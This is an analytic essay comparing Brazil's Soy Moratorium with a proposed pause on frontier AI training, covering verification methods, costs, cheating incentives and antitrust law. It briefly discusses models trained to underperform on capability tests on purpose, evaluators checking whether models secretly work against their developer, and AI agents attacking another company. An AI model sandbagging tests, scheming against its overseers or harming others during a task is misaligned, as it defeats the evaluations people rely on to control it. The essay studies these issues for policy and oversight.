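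Analysts then had to find out whether anyone was growing soy there. A soy field turns green, ripens and dries out within a few months, while pasture changes much less, so they compared images of each clearing taken over the growing season. In the early years they also flew over suspicious fields. The group matched the soy fields to farms and listed the farms that broke the rule. Traders checked the list before buying, and independent auditors checked the traders' purchases.

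The soy rule was public and easy to apply, because it depended on whether a field had forest on it in July 2008. Greenpeace, Cargill and the farmer could all check the same maps without asking anyone's permission. A clearing also stays visible for years, so an inspector who came late would still find it. A farmer could still get around the rule by clearing a plot too small to count, or by selling beans from a barred field through a neighbour's farm.

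Palm oil was harder to check, although satellites detect clearing in Indonesia as well as they do in Brazil. Palm fruit spoils quickly, so growers send it to a nearby mill within a day or two, often through a middleman, and the mill mixes fruit from many plantations. A trader can usually name its mills but not every plantation that supplies them. Campaigners who see a new clearing near a mill can therefore suspect, but not prove, that the mill took fruit grown there. This helps explain how companies that were still clearing forest could sell into supply chains with "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policies.

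### What satellites show of AI

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because each uses nearly as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images, building permits and company statements, and estimates their power use partly from their cooling equipment. Campaigners can collect some of this evidence themselves. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and found more than 30 gas turbines giving off heat.

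These methods could show that a developer was building new data centres during a pause, or that it had shut one down. But a developer that paused training would keep its data centres running to sell inference, which uses the same chips as training and also gives off heat.

A rough calculation shows how little time a hidden training run would need. Suppose a site supplies 946 megawatts to its computers, about the capacity of the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. Assume that each chip is similar to Nvidia's H100 and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. Assume also that it can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and that training uses 40% of that capacity. Then:

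number of chips = 946,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 676,000

speed of the site = 676,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second

time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.7 × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.85 million seconds, or about three weeks

A run of that size is 50 times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The developer could finish it in three weeks and spend the rest of the year serving customers from the same building. It could also train on a quarter of the chips for 12 weeks and use the rest to serve customers. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they would need less time. The electricity supplier might notice swings in power use, because chips that train together tend to speed up and slow down in step. But campaigners don't see the supplier's readings, and batteries can smooth out the swings. Unlike a cleared forest, a finished training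 run also leaves nothing for a satellite to detect later.

Releases are much easier to check. Anyone can buy access to a public model and test it. If a new model can accurately describe events that happened during the pause, its developer has probably done some training since then. A pause on releases would therefore need little monitoring, though it would not cover models kept for internal use.

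### Progress without a large training run

Outsiders with a complete record of every large pretraining run would still miss much of what makes models better. Models also improve through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they learn by attempting difficult problems. Much of the computing in this stage goes into generating the attempts, which is inference and so looks a lot like serving customers.

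Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest how far a developer can get with little improvement in pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason step by step. The comparison may be slightly off, because OpenAI changed how its models divide up text during that period. Still, if a pact in 2023 had banned only new pretraining, much of that progress could have continued.

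Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on pretraining compute would become less effective for this reason. He also cited growing evidence that pretraining was nearing its limits, which looks less convincing now. OpenAI's pretraining results began improving again with GPT-5.3 and improved much faster in 2026. A pact would therefore have to cover both pretraining and the later stages.

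Researchers also try out ideas on small models, which takes few chips. A good idea can make the next large run more effective without any extra compute. Mowshowitz quotes a pseudonymous employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, who writes as Tenobrus and says such efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If these gains continued during a pause, the developer could make up some of the lost time as soon as it restarted.

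Even the strictest rule proposed by the AI Futures Project, which would let a developer use its compute only to serve outside customers, would not stop all of the developer's progress. Developers could stockpile data for later training before the rule took effect, and their researchers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued at Anthropic when it delayed pretraining.

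AI models are doing some of the research. OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Even someone inside the company might struggle to tell this work from ordinary use of a coding assistant. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify it if they could see what the models were doing.

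### Where to draw the line

Soy had one obvious line. An AI pact could limit compute or capability, or it could set a date.

One advantage of a compute limit is that a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed it. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 set one of 10²⁶. The site in the example above would pass the first threshold in about ten hours and the second in about four days. But better algorithms produce stronger models from the same compute, so a fixed limit becomes less strict over time. The pact would also have to define which compute counts. Caputo notes that the EU law refers to the total compute used for a model's training, which may not capture the compute behind a reasoning model's abilities.

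A limit on capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, is closer to what people worry about. But a developer may not know that a model breaks the limit until it has trained the model. Developers would also have a reason to want low test scores, and might train a model to do badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project believes that auditors could probably catch this. They could give the model extra training on the tested tasks and search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance, but both checks require access to the company.

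A cutoff date for new training runs would be the closest equivalent to the soy moratorium's cutoff of July 2008. For example, the pact could say that no signatory will begin pretraining a new model after 1 January. A campaign could explain this rule in one sentence, and an evaluator with the right records could tell whether a developer had complied. The rule would still allow reinforcement learning on older models. If the pact banned that too, the parties would have to agree on the difference between improving a model and fixing a fault in it.

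A rule based on dates could also restrict the use of AI in research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to work on AI research. A model's age is easy to establish, but it is much harder to tell whether the model is doing AI research.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a test document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probability that it gave to the right one:

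log-perplexity = −(sum of ln *p* for every token) ÷ (number of tokens)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Lower scores are better. If a model assigned every correct token a probability of 40%, it would score −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. OpenAI tests its models on private code that was not in their training data, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The third column of the table converts each score back into a typical probability, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

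| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Expects major new abilities, but can't say which |

Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This would amount to a pause with a condition for ending it. But the proposal doesn't specify the condition, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited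 in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Pachocki himself cautions that different developers' figures are hard to compare, because they train and test their models on different data. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one developer's model scores 0.9 with tokens that average four bytes, and a rival's scores 0.7 with tokens that average three bytes, where lower scores are better. Dividing each score by its average bytes per token and by ln 2 gives 0.32 bits per byte for the first model and 0.34 for the rival. The first model is therefore slightly better, even though its original score was much worse.

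Willing companies can get round this problem. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private test data and reported a score of 0.819. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because both divide text into tokens the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other developers might need to use bits per byte and a shared test.

Checking whether one developer had paused pretraining would be even simpler, because outsiders could compare its latest score with its earlier ones. A campaign could ask each developer to publish its scores regularly, using the same test each time. But outsiders would have to rely on the developer for the scores, because they don't have the private test data or the unfinished models. A developer could also leave out its newest model. And perplexity is a poor measure of gains from reinforcement learning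 or step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model more capable without lowering its score.

### Methods of verification

The table compares the main ways to check a pause, including the two that campaigners can already use from outside.

| Method | What it would catch | What it would miss | Available in late 2026? | Usable without the developer's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | New or idle data centres | What the chips are computing | Yes | Yes |
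| Tests of public models | A release that breaks the limit | Models kept for internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Chip registry | Undeclared data centres | What declared chips are computing | Only partial records | Only as rough estimates |
| Workload checks | A large hidden training run | Small experiments, better algorithms | Not as an industry system | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Training and research that they can see | Whatever the company withholds | Yes, in limited form | No |
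| Whistleblowers | Deliberate cheating that staff know about | Work that few people know about | Yes, informally | Yes |

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Chip makers and cloud providers already hold much of this information, so a registry might not need the developers' help. Campaigners would still need the suppliers or a government to provide it. The Chip Security Act, which Mowshowitz says Amodei supports, would require a way to confirm the location of exported chips. With a full registry, inspectors would know how much compute each developer had, and so how much computing the developer had to account for.

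Workload checks would then compare what those chips did with what the developer said they did. The developer would keep records of its computing jobs, and inspectors would rerun a random sample. In the example above, the three-week run takes up about 6% of the site's computing time over a year. If inspectors picked 50 chip-hours at random, their chance of hitting the run at least once would be:

1 − (1 − 0.06)⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

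Spreading the run over fewer chips for longer wouldn't help the developer hide it, because it would still take up 6% of the chip-hours. But an experiment that used only 0.1% of the chip-hours would escape all 50 checks about 95% of the time. The method also depends on complete records and on inspectors being able to recognise training.

The AI Futures Project's auditors would do a less technical version of this for compute that serves customers. A dishonest developer could get around it by having an outside firm generate training data with the developer's models and then buying the data, or by training on its customers' conversations. The project would have developers promise not to do either.

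### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei called them the key step in making any commitment on pacing verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could also see much that a test of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Its example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

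Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need its approval to publish.

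METR's access might be enough to tell whether Anthropic had started a training run, since that doesn't require knowing how the model is designed. Publishing the answer could be harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly for commercial reasons. A pause agreement would need an exception to that confidentiality for a few basic facts, such as whether a run had started and how much compute it had used.

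OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing good evaluators but says the access falls well short of what Altman promised in September. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

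The public may not learn what staff tell the evaluators, either. Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can say so. In a pause, that refusal would be informative, because a developer that had kept its promise would have little reason to refuse.

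As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies were also considering a rule against evaluators working at more than one developer at a time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to hold every signatory to the same standard.

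The developers also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but evaluators still depend on the company for access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or disprove. Evaluators could check a claim such as "We have not begun pretraining a new model since 1 January" against computing records and interviews.

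Campaigners can't send evaluators into a company that doesn't want them. But they can ask a developer to let the outside evaluators it already works with check whether it has stopped, which is a much smaller request than full access. If the developer agreed and later withdrew the evaluators, the withdrawal would be public.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are the only source of inside information that campaigners can use without a developer's consent. Greenpeace investigated soy undercover, but frontier developers guard their secrets more closely than soy farms do. A large training run would be hard to hide from other employees because it needs many people to prepare the data, run the chips and test the model. A small group working on better algorithms could hide its work more easily, and might believe that the pact allowed it.

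The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify limits on compute, provided the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating. A voluntary pact would have no such penalties, and staff who spoke out could lose their jobs. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with an outside safety group. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but expects them to discourage others from sharing information.

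A developer still couldn't count on its employees to keep a secret training run quiet. Some of the people it needed for the run might have signed the July statement on pacing, and might well object. Rivals would be watching for any sign of cheating, so one credible leak could end the pact.

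## What would stopping cost, and who would pay?

Soy traders gave up very little under the Soy Moratorium because they could buy the same beans from land farmers had already cleared. A frontier developer that stopped alone would risk much of its revenue and its place among the leaders. If all developers stopped together, each would lose far less to its rivals, but suppliers, investors and users would bear more of the cost. Each developer would also have a strong reason to cheat.

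### Why restraint was cheap in soy

Farmers had so much old pasture to plant that Amazon soy output more than tripled between 2006 and 2019. Traders had to pay for monitoring and turn away some suppliers, but they never ran short of soy.

Farmers who still had forest lost more. Brazilian law let a farmer with 1,000 hectares of forest clear 200 of them, but the signatories wouldn't buy soy grown there. He could graze cattle on the land instead, usually for less money, and the pact gave him no compensation. A neighbour who had cleared his own 200 hectares before the cut-off lost nothing.

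Farmers who lost the chance to clear land legally had never agreed to the pact, and their organisations later led the campaign against it.

### What a developer would give up

Anthropic's accounts are the best guide to a developer's costs, because the company had to publish them before listing its shares in November 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

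That revenue depends heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of it in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Many customers move to the newest Claude when it appears but would have kept paying for the old one if nothing better had come out, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose 80% of its revenue after six months without a new model. The figure roughly indicates how much revenue a rival could compete for if Anthropic stopped and the rival didn't. If every developer stopped, most of those customers would have nothing better to switch to.

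Anthropic has also promised to pay for far more compute than it uses today. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* cites a draft prospectus that put the cloud agreements Anthropic can't cancel at about $450 billion over seven to ten years. Muppidi and Hirsch report that the total could reach $807 billion with the contracts it can cancel. One of these is with SpaceX, and Anthropic can leave it from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of its customers' spending is less secure, so a fall in demand would squeeze its margins.

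Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. If a pause froze revenue at that level, the five deals alone would exceed it by roughly $35 billion a year. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and investments in June and raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November. Together these would cover the gap for about six years, not counting staff, sales partners or other bills. Anthropic could survive a pause of a few months quite easily, but a pause of several years would be harder. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned that slower growth could increase the risk of default.

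The loss of competitive position is harder to measure in money. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are so close together, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so losing six weeks of work would mean losing as much progress as losing about 12 weeks would have then.

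Amodei also believes that losing the lead would make Anthropic less able to pull other companies towards safer practices. But he says that some job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and by his account those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A developer that paused might attract staff in the same way, though some researchers would leave to work on more capable models elsewhere.

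### Duties to shareholders

A stock market listing lets investors watch a developer's share price every day, but it doesn't oblige the company to train models as fast as it can. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

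Ordinary investors also have little power to overrule Anthropic's founders. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the board. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors before they bought shares that less cautious rivals might improve their models faster.

Investors who dislike a pause can still sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its staff's shares. Alphabet and Meta have no public benefit purpose in their charters, but their founders also control most of the votes. At all three companies, a campaign would have to persuade a few people, and a shareholder revolt probably couldn't force a pause or prevent one.

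### What everyone else would lose

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. That was up from $410 billion the year before. Much of the money goes on data centres, which could still run existing models during a pause. But the companies are building for demand they expect to keep growing, and a long pause would leave some of the buildings and chips underused.

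The losses would spread well beyond the technology companies, and nothing comparable happened when traders signed the soy moratorium. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. A pause that made investors doubt those expectations could reduce the pensions even of people who don't use AI.

Users would keep the models they already had but wait longer for better ones. For someone drafting emails, that might hardly matter. But Amodei expects AI to bring large gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and some people can't wait for them. Suppose a future model would have helped researchers find a treatment in January 2030, and a six-month pause delays it until July. Patients who die of the disease in those six months would miss a treatment that might have saved them, while patients who fall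 ill in 2031 would be unaffected by the delay.

This harm is real but very uncertain. Researchers might find the same treatment with existing models, or a shortage of clinical trials might delay it anyway. A pause could also prevent an accident that would have set back medical research by much more than six months. Whether people think a short delay is worth the possible loss of life will depend on how likely they think such accidents are.

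Users might also miss out on lower prices. The price of AI text processing fell 97% between the end of 2024 and late 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. Part of that drop came from more efficient models, and a strict pause on training would delay further ones.

| Who | Soy pact | One AI developer stops | All AI developers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Monitoring costs | Customers, staff and position | Slower growth against fixed compute bills |
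| Firms that didn't sign | Farmers lose a market for soy from new land | Rivals gain customers | Suppliers lose orders |
| Users | Almost nothing | Little, since they can switch | Better models, and perhaps lower prices |
| Investors | Almost nothing | Losses at one company | Possible losses across the stock market |

### Could a pause save money?

Stopping would also remove a developer's largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. The company made an operating loss of $693 million in that period. Without the $5.93 billion, it would have made an operating profit of more than $5 billion.

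Anthropic couldn't simply stop paying for compute it had already ordered, but it might be able to sell more of that compute, because it says its customers want more than it can supply. Each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue, so it could earn a lot by using even some of its research chips to serve customers.

These savings would be most dependable in a joint pause. A developer that stopped alone would have more compute to sell, but customers might not want its older model for long. In a joint pause no model would fall behind, but all the developers would have spare compute to sell at once. They would probably compete by cutting prices that had already fallen sharply. The savings could therefore end up with customers, which would make up for some of what they lost.

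Developers haven't chosen to pause on their own, which suggests that they expect much larger profits from better models later. A campaign could still argue to worried investors that a pause would let developers stop spending heavily on a risky future and make money from what they already sell, at least for a while.

### How the market reacted to Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value. By 3 December they traded at about $121, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*.

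But investors may not have been rewarding caution either. *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had fallen 26.5% in the first four days after the listing, and that the announcement came during a wider recovery in AI stocks. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports that some analysts credited the safety measures with increasing trust in the company, but also that some buyers were probably looking for a bargain. Alphabet, which had not announced a delay, rose 7.4% the same day, though the two rises aren't independent because Alphabet owns part of Anthropic.

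*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists three more possible causes:

- reports that Anthropic was about to announce a finding about the security of encryption
- rumours that its November revenue had beaten expectations
- the addition of its shares to MSCI's global indices at the close of trading that day, which meant that funds following those indices had to buy them

Researchers usually measure the effect of an announcement on a share price by comparing that day's return with the return they would normally expect, given the rest of the market. Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks, at prices from about $74 to $109, so nobody knew what return was normal. With this much other news as well, one day's rise is almost no evidence that investors like delays. It is slightly better evidence that a six-week delay doesn't frighten them, since any fear was too small to outweigh the other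 influences on the price.

We can learn even less about the delay from the available customer data. Google had just released its Gemini 4 models, including Neon, which came out on 18 November and cost 25% less to use than Claude Opus 5.5. At the end of the month, customers of OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, spent more in a day on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. A month earlier, only about a quarter of their spending on the two companies had gone to Google, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

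The shift towards Google began before Amodei's announcement, so Anthropic's slowdown did not start it. Customers had also not lost anything they could have bought, because Anthropic had not yet trained the model it was delaying. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the figures cover one platform, not the whole industry. Large companies are slower to switch providers. Zonebourse cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55% of large companies' spending on direct access to AI models, and Google 9%.

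The OpenRouter figures still give reason to worry about a longer pause. Some customers switched within weeks when a rival released a cheap, capable model, even though Anthropic had been releasing new models too. A developer that stopped alone for a year would face several such releases. The first fair test of whether Anthropic's actual delay loses it customers will come when rivals release models that its next one would have competed with.

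### When would a signatory keep its promise?

A firm that has joined a pact can save itself these costs by breaking it secretly. If it cares only about its own profit, it will comply when cheating would cost it more, on average, than it would gain:

comply if *p* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that others detect the cheating, *L* is the firm's loss if they do, and *G* is its gain from breaking the pact. The values below are invented, so only the comparison between them matters.

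A soy trader gains little by buying forbidden beans, because permitted ones are just as good. If that gain is 1, the trader would lose 5 when McDonald's and other customers found out, and the chance of detection is 90%, then cheating costs the trader 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average. That is well above the gain, so the trader complies.

An AI developer might gain 20 by secretly training a better model than its rivals, and lose 30 if it was caught. If outsiders have a 30% chance of catching it, its average loss from cheating is 0.3 × 30 = 9. That is less than the gain of 20, so the developer does better by cheating, even though exposure would hurt it six times as much as it would hurt the soy trader. The pact can hold only if the chance of detection is above *G* ÷ *L*, which here is 20 ÷ 30, or about 67%.

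| Case | Gain from cheating | Loss if exposed | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soy | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| AI | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| AI, with twice the loss on exposure | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| AI, with a shorter pause | 8 | 30 | 27% |
| AI, with exposure in time to stop the training run | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The last row needs a different formula because any detection comes before the new model is finished, so the developer gains only if it isn't caught. In the other rows, the developer already has the model when it is caught, so it keeps the gain. In the last row, it complies when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, so the chance of detection must be above *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), which is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Frequent checks during a pause would therefore be more useful than a thorough audit at the end.

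Satellites and tests of public models probably wouldn't have even a 40% chance of detecting a hidden training run, but evaluators with access to computing records might. Large customers could make a developer lose more if caught cheating by promising to leave. A shorter pause would also help, because a cheating developer would have less time to get ahead.

Some developers would keep their promise even if they could profit by breaking it, so the model overstates the risk of cheating in that respect. But it also leaves out a risk, because it considers only one firm's temptation. A developer that would never cheat for profit might still resume training because it suspected that its rivals had.

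### Would developers stop if the others did?

If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios suggested, each would continue even if it knew the others had stopped. An assurance game is less hopeless, because each firm prefers to stop if it is sure the others will, and continues only for fear of stopping alone. The table gives invented scores for one firm facing one rival, with higher scores better for the firm.

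| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| The firm continues and its rival stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| The firm stops and its rival continues | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the first two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm whose rival has stopped can raise its score from 3 to 4 by continuing, so an agreement to stop will collapse unless someone punishes firms that break it. In the assurance game, the same move lowers the firm's score from 4 to 3, so an agreement can hold without punishment. But two firms that are both racing will keep racing, because neither wants to stop first.

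If a firm thinks its rival will stop with probability *q*, stopping scores 4*q* on average and continuing scores 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so stopping is better when *q* is above 50%. If the firm has four rivals, stopping is better only when all four stop, and it treats their decisions as independent, it must be about 84% sure of each, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

Developers mostly describe themselves as in an assurance game, where each would be cautious if the others were too. Altman wrote in September that safety measures have significant costs but that "pacing will be well worth this cost", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. UA.News reports that OpenAI later asked for common rules because a more cautious company would otherwise lose out to competitors, and that OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control of it.

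These statements are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to stop and so has reason to praise a joint slowdown and then continue. Actions that require a sacrifice are stronger evidence. Anthropic delayed its next model without any promise from its rivals, which is more than we would expect in either game. This suggests it thought a short delay was worthwhile whatever the others did. OpenAI said it was putting off its stock market listing while it worked on safety, but Yeni Şafak reports that it also wanted to see how investors received Anthropic's listing.

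The answer also depends on whether the pact requires companies to slow down or to pause completely. Amodei argued in September that slowing AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, which is fairly believable. He hasn't made that claim about a full pause, and his objection that the world would lose the benefits of AI would still apply if every rival stopped.

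The developers may also differ in whether they would stop if the others did. Meta did not endorse pacing when the other American companies did. If Meta would rather continue while the rest stopped, the others would have good reason to doubt that the pact would hold, even if each of them wanted it.

A campaign could test these claims by asking each developer to promise in writing to stop if named rivals did, and to let outsiders check that it had stopped. A company that really preferred a joint stop would risk little by agreeing, because the promise would bind it only once the others had stopped. One hoping to get ahead would probably object to the checks.

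## Would governments and antitrust law allow a pact?

Each AI developer could lawfully pause on its own, but American courts might treat an agreement among developers to pause as an illegal cartel, even if its only purpose was safety. Congress could exempt such an agreement or order every developer to pause, but neither step looked imminent at the end of 2026. Even a legal victory might not save a pact. Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the Soy Moratorium in August 2026, but a state tax law had helped drive the main traders out of it seven months earlier.

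### How the soy pact came apart

Opponents of the soy pact attacked it through competition law and taxes. Farm organisations and committees of Brazil's Congress complained to CADE, the national competition authority. In August 2025 its investigators opened a case against Abiove, Anec and about 30 companies, and ordered the signatories to suspend the pact during the case or be fined R$250,000 (roughly $45,000) a day. A federal court blocked the order a few days later, according to Lefosse, and in November a Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, froze all proceedings over the pact.

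So no competition ruling was in force when the traders left. On 1 January 2026, a Mato Grosso law took effect that withdrew tax benefits from companies in the pact. Four days later, the state's governor announced that Abiove and major traders were leaving. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026) called the tax change a key factor and found that about two-thirds of the participating companies were no longer listed on the pact's website. The CADE case may have made leaving easier, since companies that stayed could still have lost the case. But the traders had kept the pact going for months after CADE's order, and they left within days of the tax law taking effect. The pact had lasted partly because it cost them little, and the law made staying in it more expensive.

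On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that both the pact and the states' tax penalties were constitutional. Companies may therefore refuse to buy soy from newly cleared land, but states may deny tax breaks to companies that do. Greenpeace Brazil's legal coordinator, Angela Barbarulo, told AP that there was "an apparent contradiction" in praising the pact's environmental importance while upholding laws that weaken it. Abiove welcomed the end of years of legal uncertainty but referred to the pact in the past tense, which AP took as a sign that the ruling was unlikely to revive it. Mato Grosso's soy farmers promised to fight any new agreement that imposed the same restrictions.

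CADE followed the Supreme Court's ruling and dismissed its own case in September, without deciding whether the pact had broken competition law. The farmers' association argued that parts of the case could continue and that CADE should preserve its evidence. CADE rejected these arguments on 7 October, closed the case permanently and fined the association R$250,000 for trying to delay the outcome. A federal court suspended the fine a week later. Lefosse thinks the case reinforced the idea that authorities should examine an environmental agreement's effects on competition before calling it illegal. But CADE never did this for the soy pact, so other industries can learn little from the case about which agreements would be legal.

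An American government that disliked an AI pact could also make membership expensive without going to court. It could stop buying from the members, for example, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts won't consider any justification for them. If all the bakers in a town agreed to bake fewer loaves, they couldn't defend the agreement by arguing that eating less bread would improve people's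 health.

A pause looks much like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to make or sell their next product. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court that saw a pause this way would find it illegal per se. The soy pact limited output less, because the traders refused soy from certain fields but could buy as much as they wanted from others.

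Developers would ask the court to apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about a limit on televised college football games. The Court said limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but made an exception because sports teams can't compete without agreeing on some rules. It still struck down the limit. AI developers would find it harder to claim the same exception, since each can build a model without its rivals' help.

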